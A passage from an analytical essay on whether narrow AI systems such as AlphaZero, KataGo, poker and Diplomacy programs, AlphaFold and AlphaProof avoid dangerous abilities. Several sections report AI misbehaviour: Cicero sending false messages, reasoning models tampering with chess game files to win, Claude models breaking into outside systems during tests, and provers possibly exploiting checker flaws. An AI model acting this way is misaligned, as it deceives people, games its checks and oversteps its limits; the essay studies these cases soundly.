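That explanation relies on how AlphaZero was built. Researchers have also examined trained chess networks to find out what they compute.

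In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They ran positions from 100,000 human games through the network and recorded its internal activity. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict each concept from that activity. Some concepts came from Stockfish's evaluation function, and they programmed another 116 themselves. If a probe predicts a concept better from the network's activity than from the raw board, the network has probably computed something related to it.

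Many of the probes worked, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. After ten layers, a probe accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall assessment of a position. Early in training, the value estimate depended mostly on material, and king safety and mobility became important later. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The network therefore represents what the opponent could do next, which is the closest it comes to a model of another mind, but it does not represent who the opponent is or what they believe.

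McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe shows only a correlation, since the network may use something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, went further by altering a network's activity. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search turned off to find out whether the network itself looks ahead to future moves or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

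They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position, for instance by adding or removing a piece, and copied the network's activity for a single square from the altered position into its processing of the original. This had little effect for most squares, but a large effect for the square where the player's following move would land, two turns later. Changing the activity for that square reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. A probe could also identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and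 considers more than one line of play.

Leela's network sometimes finds the right move in an intermediate layer but outputs a wrong one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its processing stopped at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which this happened. In 97 per cent of them, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the right move than after the move it chose. The late layers had shifted towards safe play, and most of the solutions required a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

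This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's point that a system may have an ability nobody sees it use, though the ability in this case was better chess.

Probes find only the concepts that researchers think to test. Schut and colleagues therefore searched AlphaZero's activity without a list of human concepts. They kept patterns that occurred in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another network could learn from. After four leading grandmasters studied example positions, they found AlphaZero's moves more often. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The search found knowledge that people lacked, but it was still knowledge of chess, as we would expect from a system trained only on chess.

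### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Experiments have also found weaknesses in Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but could not see the network's weights.

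The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, when the literal scoring rules put the adversary ahead. After blocking this trick, they trained another adversary, which learned a better one. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against this adversary while using enough search to be much stronger than any human. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

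The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Even with a search of ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on good home equipment, KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

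KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions of this kind. The old adversary then lost all 50 games in one test, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games against a version of KataGo searching at a superhuman level.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others.

- KataGo continued to train on ring positions, but a new adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary beat a slightly older version with a completely different trick, which involved getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.
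- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to stop it. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing, then won 81 per cent of games at a moderate level of search.
- They trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it fell for the ring attack too.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays itself meets opponents with the same blind spots, so none of them exploits the mistake.

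Soares suggested that AlphaZero works by memorising many shallow patterns, and the Go results fit this fairly well. People can explain the defence against the ring attack to a beginner, but KataGo did not learn it reliably even from training designed to teach it. However, Leela's network looks several moves ahead in some positions, which a collection of shallow patterns would not do. These systems' skill seems to be deep in positions like those that arise in self-play and to fail quite suddenly outside them.

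Both sides of the dispute can cite KataGo's failures in unfamiliar situations. A defender of the entanglement claim can say that Go programs lack the robust understanding needed to invent things, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about systems that have it. A critic can reply that Go programs far surpassed human professionals without that understanding, so it was less necessary than people thought. The critic is right about Go, where most games stay close to what the program has practised. But unfamiliar situations are normal in research, and a system that failed in them as KataGo does would be of little use.

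### Bluffing without a model of people

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position. In poker, each player holds private cards, and in Stratego, a board game about two armies, neither player can see the ranks of the other's pieces. Players can gain from misleading their opponents in poker and Stratego, so these games are a better test than chess and Go of whether narrow systems stay free of dangerous abilities.

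In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, then made the better ones more likely.

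The poker program learned to bluff because bluffing wins money. Suppose there is £100 in the pot and a player bets another £100. The opponent must risk £100 to win £200. If the player bets only with strong hands, the opponent should always fold, and the strong hands earn very little. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling wins £200 a third of the time and loses £100 otherwise, so the opponent gains nothing on average whether they call or fold. A learning program can find a balance like this by trial and error, without any concept of a lie.

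Pluribus represents its opponents in a limited way that was not derived from data about people. When it searches during a hand, it allows for each opponent to continue in one of four styles: Pluribus's own basic strategy, or one of three versions of it with more folding, calling or raising. It also keeps track of which cards they might hold.

DeepNash, a DeepMind program, does something similar in Stratego. According to Wang and colleagues, the game's tree of possible positions is 10<sup>175</sup> times larger than Go's. DeepNash learned by self-play and uses no search. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that it won 84 per cent of its ranked matches against expert human players on an online platform. In one game it chased a valuable enemy piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its strongest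 piece. The opponent attacked the scout with a spy, which can defeat the strongest piece but not a scout, and lost the spy.

Both programs deceive people well enough to beat experts, but only about cards and pieces. Pluribus cannot use its bluffing to hide a file from its developers, because it can only fold, call or raise, and it predicts only how a hand will turn out. Still, the two programs show that a system can have one part of a dangerous ability without the rest, and that even a narrow system will acquire that part if doing so helps it win.

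### Cicero

The board game Diplomacy also requires players to negotiate. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and they talk in private before revealing their moves simultaneously. No one can win without allies, but the rules don't force players to keep their promises.

Self-play is not enough for Diplomacy, because a program that practises only with itself may settle on habits that human players don't share. Meta's researchers therefore built Cicero with two components that AlphaZero lacks. One was a language model, trained first on internet text and then on messages from about 40,000 online games. The other was a planner that predicted what human players would do, partly from records of human games, and chose moves accordingly, which then guided the messages Cicero wrote. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with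 strategic reasoning* (2022) reports that, over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of players who took part in more than one game.

The team said it had designed Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. Its messages were supposed to reflect the moves it was planning when it sent them. Under this design, Cicero could break a promise without having lied if its plan changed afterwards.

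Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception: A survey of examples, risks, and potential solutions* (2024). In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a plan to attack England and then offered England its support. A change of mind doesn't explain the offer, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack. In another case, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

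On the other hand, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues found in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) that Cicero had difficulty deceiving and persuading people. In about two dozen games with human players, Cicero usually won, but its success depended largely on strong tactics.

These findings are compatible. Park and colleagues showed that Cicero sometimes sent false messages that served its position, and its developers' efforts to make it honest didn't fully prevent this. Its skill at manipulation was still modest. The abilities Cicero needed matter more to the entanglement claim than how often it lied. To negotiate with people, it needed a model of their behavior and a command of their language, which the other game-playing systems didn't need.

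Cicero was narrow in the sense that it was built for one game, Diplomacy. Building a system for one task keeps it from learning an ability only if the task doesn't reward that ability. Chess doesn't reward lying, so AlphaZero cannot lie. But poker programs learned some bluffing because poker rewards misleading bets, and Cicero learned some persuasion because Diplomacy rewards it. A developer who wants a harmless narrow system should therefore consider what the task rewards, as well as how many tasks the system can do.

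### General-purpose models and the edge of the board

A general-purpose model brings outside knowledge to any game it plays. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour, told several such models to win against a strong chess program. Some tampered with the game's files instead of trying to outplay the program.

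The same thing can happen on a larger scale. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search of the test records had missed one of the four incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

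The boundary of the Claude models' test depended on a network setting, and a mistake in that setting removed it. AlphaZero could not have done either of these things, even on a computer with full internet access, because its neural network has never received information about files or other computers.

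## What AlphaFold knows about proteins and what it does not

AlphaZero is harmless largely because its world model covers only a board. That explanation doesn't apply to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of real molecules, so if AlphaFold is also harmless, there must be another reason.

### Why folding was hard to predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen established that, under the right conditions, the order of the amino acids contains the information needed to reach that shape. So a computer can, in principle, work out the shape from the order alone.

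One way to predict a protein's shape is to look for the one with the lowest free energy, because the chain settles into that shape. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) explains that it is hard to write an energy formula that is both accurate and quick enough to compute, and that even with a perfect formula, there are far too many shapes to try. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> shapes.

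The other approach uses evolution. Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel and the protein may stop working, unless a second mutation makes the other one positive. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program can look for such pairs in related proteins to help predict which parts of the chain touch.

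Researchers had used both approaches for years before AlphaFold. According to Jumper and colleagues, the predictions were still far less accurate than experiments in most cases where no one had solved the structure of a closely related protein.

### From sequence to structure

A user gives AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, a protein's sequence of amino acids. Ordinary search programs then look through databases for related sequences and line them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. They also fetch known structures of up to four related proteins to use as templates, if any exist.

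The neural network works with two arrays of numbers. One starts as the table of related sequences. The other, the pair representation, has a cell for every pair of positions in the chain, so a chain of 200 amino acids has 40,000 cells. Each cell gradually fills with information about how its two amino acids are placed relative to each other.

Both arrays pass through 48 blocks of layers, which Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer. In every block, patterns in the related sequences update the pair representation, which in turn influences how the network processes the sequences. The network also compares pairs in groups of three. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, A and C can be at most 10 ångströms apart. The designers built the calculation around such triangles because a set of distances that breaks this rule can't describe a real object.

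The structure module then places each amino acid in space, treating it as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them in several rounds. The chain can break during this process, so the module can correct one part without moving the rest. Small additional networks set the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone.

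AlphaFold feeds its result back into the network and repeats the process, which its designers call recycling. To see the intermediate steps, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the network's 48 blocks. Over four passes, this gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein. The network reached the final shape of the protein LmrP within the first few layers, but it kept rearranging the pieces of ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, almost to the end.

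AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted distances around it match the true structure. A score above 90 means the prediction will probably agree closely with experiment, and a score above 70 means the backbone is probably right. Biologists need this score because a wrong structure can look as convincing as a correct one.

### Training and the 2020 test

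DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory results, had released by 30 April 2018. The main part of the training loss is, apart from a constant factor,

$$L = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(d_{ki},\, d_{\max})$$

To calculate *d<sub>ki</sub>*, the program lines up the predicted and true structures at amino acid *k* and measures how far atom *i* is from its correct position. It does this for all *K* amino acids and *N* atoms. The cap, *d*<sub>max</sub>, keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. Lining up the structures at each amino acid also penalises mirror images, which have the right distances between atoms but don't match the real protein.

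The archive was small by the standards of machine learning, so DeepMind enlarged the training set with AlphaFold's own output. A first version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences. The researchers kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, taking 75 per cent of its examples from these predictions and 25 per cent from the archive. Training took about 11 days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores. AlphaFold also searches databases for related sequences, and one of these databases contains 2.2 billion sequences.

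AlphaFold 2 was tested in 2020 at CASP14, the 14th round of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they are about to publish, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratories' structures. AlphaFold 2 had a large lead in backbone accuracy, and Jumper and colleagues reported a median error of 1.5 ångströms across all atoms, compared with 3.5 for the best alternative. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports a median score of 92.4 on CASP's 100-point accuracy scale. Even on the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the runners-up scored below 60. An assessor who didn't yet know whose predictions these were remarked that the group had either come close to solving the folding problem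 or cheated somehow.

From the start, AlphaFold 2 was substantially less accurate when its search found fewer than about 30 related sequences. It was also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein.

### AlphaFold 3 and the field in 2026

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step, a method called diffusion. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) explains that the model relies less on evolutionary data and treats all kinds of atoms more uniformly, so DeepMind could train it on nearly all the available structures. In a standard test of placing a small molecule on a protein, AlphaFold 3 came within 2 ångströms of the true position about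 81 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier program.

Structure prediction for single proteins has little room left to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the problem "nearly solved" for single domains, the parts of a protein that each fold as a unit, because the 2024 contestants missed none of the folds. CASP (2026) saw signs of a plateau in the same results and devoted the next round to problems on which deep learning "has yet to deliver". These include RNA, proteins with few known relatives, proteins that take several shapes, and immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target.

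The results of that round, CASP17, came out in late November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for both single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best of the resulting structures. A first place shows only that the team did better than the others, so immune complexes may still be hard to predict.

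Some of the most advanced work is now private. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), built to make accurate predictions for molecules unlike those in its training data. Scientific American described it as even more powerful than AlphaFold 3, but the company published only a 27-page report and did not release the model. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team.

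General-purpose models haven't caught up with AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked 12 leading coding agents to predict the CASP16 structures without the help of other neural networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on the 100-point scale when it could search the protein databases and 24.1 when it could not. With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 where a similar known structure existed, but scored less than half as well where none did. In ordinary use, though, an agent could simply run AlphaFold.

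### Prediction without action

AlphaZero chooses moves by comparing what would follow from them, whereas AlphaFold produces its output without comparing what different outputs would lead to in the world. It outputs a set of coordinates, which have no effect on how the protein folds in the cell. The repeated adjustments in the structure module resemble a search, but they only improve an estimate. The training loss measures the distance to a known structure and does not depend on what people later do with a prediction.

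The two systems are therefore different kinds of counterexample. AlphaZero has means-end search but only has knowledge of a game, while AlphaFold has valuable knowledge of the real world but no means-end search. Someone who defends the entanglement claim can accept both examples fairly easily, because the system they worry about combines means-end search with knowledge of the real world.

Adding a search to AlphaFold isn't hard. Roney and Ovchinnikov connected two copies of it. The first turned an arbitrary sequence into a candidate structure, and the second scored how well that structure suited the target protein. Their program then kept adjusting the arbitrary sequence to raise the score. For 50 of 123 proteins without related sequences, this gave a clearly better structure than AlphaFold's normal procedure. A similar search can start from a desired shape and look for a sequence that folds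 into it, which is one way to design new proteins.

The nearness version of the claim holds that a small change could make a safe system dangerous. Adding a search to AlphaFold was a small change, and it made a pure predictor part of a system that optimises. But unlike the planner that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed, the combined system can represent only molecules. It explores only sequences and shapes and can no more plan against its owners than AlphaFold could, so the change brought AlphaFold hardly any closer to being dangerous.

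### Has it learned physics?

AlphaFold might have learned something close to the physics that makes one shape more stable than another. If so, it should still predict accurately for proteins unlike any in its training data. Or it might have stored many known shapes and learned which sequences go with them, in which case its predictions should get worse as proteins differ more from those in the training data.

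AlphaFold does more than look up answers. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains published after its training data cutoff, leaving out any with a close relative in the training set. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, which is still very accurate.

Roney and Ovchinnikov argue that AlphaFold has learned an energy function. They use "energy" loosely, to mean any function whose value is best near the true structure and gets worse further away, rather than the free energy of physics. They think AlphaFold uses the related sequences to find roughly the right region among all possible shapes, then uses the energy function to improve the structure.

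To test this, they withheld the related sequences and used 133 proteins with known structures, each with thousands of decoys, which are computer-made structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, after removing most of the side-chain atoms so that the decoy wouldn't reveal its own sequence. They then ranked the decoys by multiplying two of AlphaFold's confidence measures by the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output.

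The ranking matched the decoys' true quality with an average correlation of 0.925, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepAccNet, a neural network built to judge structures, reached 0.831, and the energy formula of Rosetta, a long-established program, reached 0.760. AlphaFold could recognise good structures that it could not find itself. When it had neither related sequences nor a template, its own predictions for these proteins averaged only 0.408 on a similarity scale that runs to 1. The method also beat every rival at ranking structures from CASP14, whose answers were not public when DeepMind trained AlphaFold, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result.

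If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, AlphaFold's skill extends further beyond its training data than its ordinary predictions suggest. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues doubt this in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024). They studied fold-switching proteins, which can change from one folded shape to a very different one. They reasoned that a system that had learned the energetics of folding should find both shapes, because both are stable enough for experimenters to observe.

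They took 92 such proteins whose two shapes were both probably in AlphaFold 2's training data, and made more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold, including two methods other groups had developed to bring out alternative shapes. Together, the methods found both shapes for 32 of the 92, or 35 per cent. AlphaFold 3 alone found both for seven. The researchers then made about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins from outside the training data. AlphaFold succeeded with one, which was the closest relative of a fold switcher that was probably in the training data.

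Chakravarty and colleagues also tried Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method on 76 of the proteins. This time AlphaFold scored two real shapes of the same protein, and it gave the more stable shape the better score half of the time, no better than chance.

Their most direct evidence of memorisation comes from RfaH, a bacterial protein. One end of RfaH forms a bundle of helices while attached to the rest of the protein, and this form is probably in the training data. On its own, that end folds into a flat sheet. Given only the sequence of that end, with no related sequences and no recycling, AlphaFold predicted helices in all 25 attempts.

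The fold-switching test is harsh in one respect, because DeepMind trained AlphaFold to output the single structure most likely to appear in the archive. It is unsurprising that it often misses a second one. The ranking method's failure is harder to excuse, since a good energy function would have picked out the more stable shape. But that failure doesn't refute the earlier result, because Roney and Ovchinnikov's decoys ranged from good to bad, whereas Chakravarty and colleagues compared two shapes that both occur in nature. AlphaFold may well have learned enough to reject a bad shape but not enough to choose between two good ones.

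### Removing the binding site

Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three other programs that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. They began with the human protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of CDK2's amino acids touch the ATP. In one version, they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the space where the ATP would sit. In a third, they replaced each amino acid with one that had very different properties.

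With the glycine version, all four programs put the ATP in the same site as before. This counts less against the programs than it might seem to, because in the researchers' physics simulations the ATP stayed in the emptied site 42 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the unaltered protein. The ATP never stayed in the simulations of the other two versions, yet all four programs still placed it in the original site in the third version, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

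The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on altered versions of 285 complexes. For each type of alteration, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the small molecule in its original place in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly.

Memory of particular structures doesn't fully explain this. Masters and colleagues repeated the experiment with a complex that wasn't in any of the programs' training data, and AlphaFold 3 again hardly changed its prediction. They suspect that the inputs are the cause. After a handful of amino acids are changed, a database search will probably still return the same related proteins, so the program receives nearly the same evidence as before. In other tests, AlphaFold 3 did show some sensitivity to chemistry. When the researchers replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with groups that had a strong positive charge, it placed the molecule partly outside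 the site.

Other evidence is also mixed. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of cofolding programs correlates strongly with how similar a test case is to the training data, whichever measure of success the researchers chose. But *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes and three virtual screens* cites experiments in which researchers looking for new molecules that bind to a protein found about as many good ones with AlphaFold 2's structures as with laboratory structures.

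AlphaFold seems to generalise well to new proteins produced by evolution, and badly to changes that evolution would have eliminated. KataGo's failures followed a similar pattern. A partial model of the physics appears to be enough to predict natural proteins, but inventors have less reason to trust AlphaFold when designing proteins with no relatives in nature.

### Does skill with proteins spread to other subjects?

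Researchers can't use AlphaFold to test whether training on proteins improves unrelated abilities, because it can only output structures. But they can train a language model on proteins and then test it on unrelated tasks. This is close to the experiment needed to test the method-relative version of the entanglement claim, since it shows whether training for one skill also improves others.

Two projects from Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained the same language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on protein structures and got opposite results. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained it on questions about 1,000 protein structures, such as whether two amino acids touch. Its average accuracy on ten tests of spatial, scientific and general reasoning rose from 45.09 to 48.33 per cent, although the tests gave it no protein structures. When the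 researchers assigned the wrong answers to the training questions, the average fell slightly, so the model does seem to have learned something from the true structures. The training did not help Gemma-4, a model from another family. In *Calpha* (2026), training Qwen to predict protein structures lowered its accuracy on 350 general questions from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent.

Liu and colleagues found a real but small gain, and the largest improvements were in reasoning about networks and space, which are obviously related to folded chains. Neither project tested for deception or any other dangerous ability. Qwen was also trained on a great deal of human writing before it was trained on proteins, so even a large improvement in such abilities could have come from knowledge it already had. AlphaFold started without that knowledge, and protein structures could not supply it.

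### What people supplied

AlphaZero made its own training data by playing games. AlphaFold could not do that, because checking a structure requires a laboratory. Experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins by 2021, which at six months apiece comes to 50,000 years of work. Other biologists had collected the billions of sequences, which record the results of a very long series of trials by natural selection.

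People also chose the problem. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that DeepMind had picked one where it could show "whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". Moult and the other organisers had spent a quarter of a century making that possible by agreeing on measures of accuracy and keeping the answers secret until the predictions were in. DeepMind's researchers then built geometry into the network, including the triangles, so it had less to learn from limited data. Biologists still have to decide which proteins are worth studying and what to do with AlphaFold's predictions.

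Someone who accepts the entanglement claim can object that humans supplied the general intelligence. People saw that protein structures mattered, invented the instruments to measure them, and turned an open scientific question into a closed domain. AlphaFold did the last step, which was to predict the structures. On this view, it is much closer to a very large calculator than to a specialised scientist, and its harmlessness is little evidence that a machine that could also do the earlier steps would be harmless.

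This description of AlphaFold is mostly right, though "calculator" undersells it, since many able people had spent decades looking for a procedure for the last step without finding one. But those who favour narrow AI can reply that they want this division of labour, in which people do the work that requires judgement about the world and the machine does a part that requires no such judgement but is too hard for them. The objection is a good one against the claim that AlphaFold could replace scientists, but it has little force against someone who only wants scientists to have better tools.

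The reply holds only if people can prepare enough problems in this way. Few fields have an archive like the Protein Data Bank, and even structural biology lacks enough data for some problems. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* names scarce data as a major obstacle to predicting how drugs bind, and CASP's list of unsolved problems includes several where related examples are rare. Building another AlphaFold for one of those problems may first require years of laboratory work to produce the data.

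## Theorem provers, from AlphaProof to general-purpose models

AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had taken decades to measure. A theorem prover gets feedback far more easily, because a computer can check its proofs and the prover can always try another statement. Mathematics is the clearest test of whether a machine can do very hard intellectual work without dangerous abilities, because people can accept a checked proof without trusting the system that wrote it or even understanding the argument.

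### Formal proof and Lean

Mathematicians usually write proofs for each other and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, so a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. Writing one by hand is slow. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 years of human labour.

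Lean treats a mathematical statement as a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that kind. For example, a proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a short program that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that the object fits the description. People usually have Lean build the object by giving it commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of things still to prove. They can also cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

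A successful check doesn't rule out errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask about a proof, especially one that an AI wrote.

- Does the formal statement match the intended one? Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a plausible Lean version that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0 + 0 = 0.
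- Does the code compile? When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.
- Does the code prove exactly that statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

AI has made the last question more pressing. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in software, including those in Lean's kernel. Training rewards a prover for whatever the checker accepts, so a prover that came across such a flaw could score well without proving anything, even if it had no model of people.

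Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under human supervision, along with a proof that this kernel cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so readers don't have to trust Claude that it is correct.

### What Yudkowsky granted in 2021

In their September 2021 conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make "dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us all". Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little, although he wouldn't know how to build such an AI safely.

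Yudkowsky then described a design that might prove the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory that he imagined to be only slightly beyond human reach. A "shallow mind" would learn huge numbers of simple proof patterns through self-play. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but a large memory and a deep search might make up for that. Ngo said he was imagining a stronger mind, one that understands mathematics more deeply than humans and perhaps understands nothing else. Yudkowsky didn't respond directly to this idea.

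Ngo also thought that mathematics is mostly pattern recognition, whereas running a company takes more long-term memory and motivation. Yudkowsky objected that "human math is very much about goals", because people set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought a network like GPT-3 would need something like AlphaZero's search around it to supply direction, but that this outer program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. In that case, a prover that was superhuman but "not agentic" would be much easier to build, though he added that things might turn out otherwise.

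This was a substantial concession, but Yudkowsky knew of no theorem whose machine-readable proof would save the world, and he had in mind a prover that did not have to explain its theorems to humans. When Ngo suggested moving from theorems to science, he replied that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and think up experiments, so an AI scientist would have to model that world.

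His remark about goals is true of mathematics, but it doesn't show that a prover has goals outside mathematics. It matters what the goals are about, and we can inspect AlphaProof's goals directly.

### How AlphaProof finds a proof

AlphaProof is close to the design Yudkowsky described, with a network that suggests steps and a search modelled on AlphaZero's. Hubert and colleagues describe a network with 3 billion weights that reads Lean's current list of assumptions and goals, then suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

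Suppose the goal is to show that there is a prime number larger than *n*. A good first tactic is to let *p* be the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This leaves two goals, to show that *p* is prime and that *p* is larger than *n*. The first holds by definition. The second holds because every prime up to *n* divides *n*!, so dividing *n*! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1, and none of them can be *p*.

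Every tactic costs one point, so the value *V* of a position is minus the number of steps still needed. The search converts the value of each possible tactic into a score

$$Q = \gamma^{-V-1}$$

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic estimated to have one step left would score 1, one with five steps left would score 0.66, and one with 20 steps left would score 0.14. As in AlphaZero, the search balances this score against a bonus for promising tactics that it has rarely tried.

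When a proof splits into several goals, the search must prove all of them, so the hardest one limits the position's value. The search therefore replaces *Q* with 1 − *Q* when choosing which goal to work on, so that it tries the hardest one first. This avoids wasting time on the others if the hardest turns out to be impossible.

AlphaZero's chess network chooses from a fixed list of moves, but a tactic can be any text that Lean can parse. AlphaProof's network therefore generates a few tactics for each position, and more for positions that the search visits often. Lean runs each one, and the search discards those that fail.

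The training had four stages.

1. The network learned to predict human-written code and mathematical text, going over its 300 billion tokens about 50 times.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib.
3. A version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It made several attempts at each, which gave around 80 million formal statements. On 50 typical olympiad problems, its translations were right 60 per cent of the time, but a wrong translation is still a statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove.
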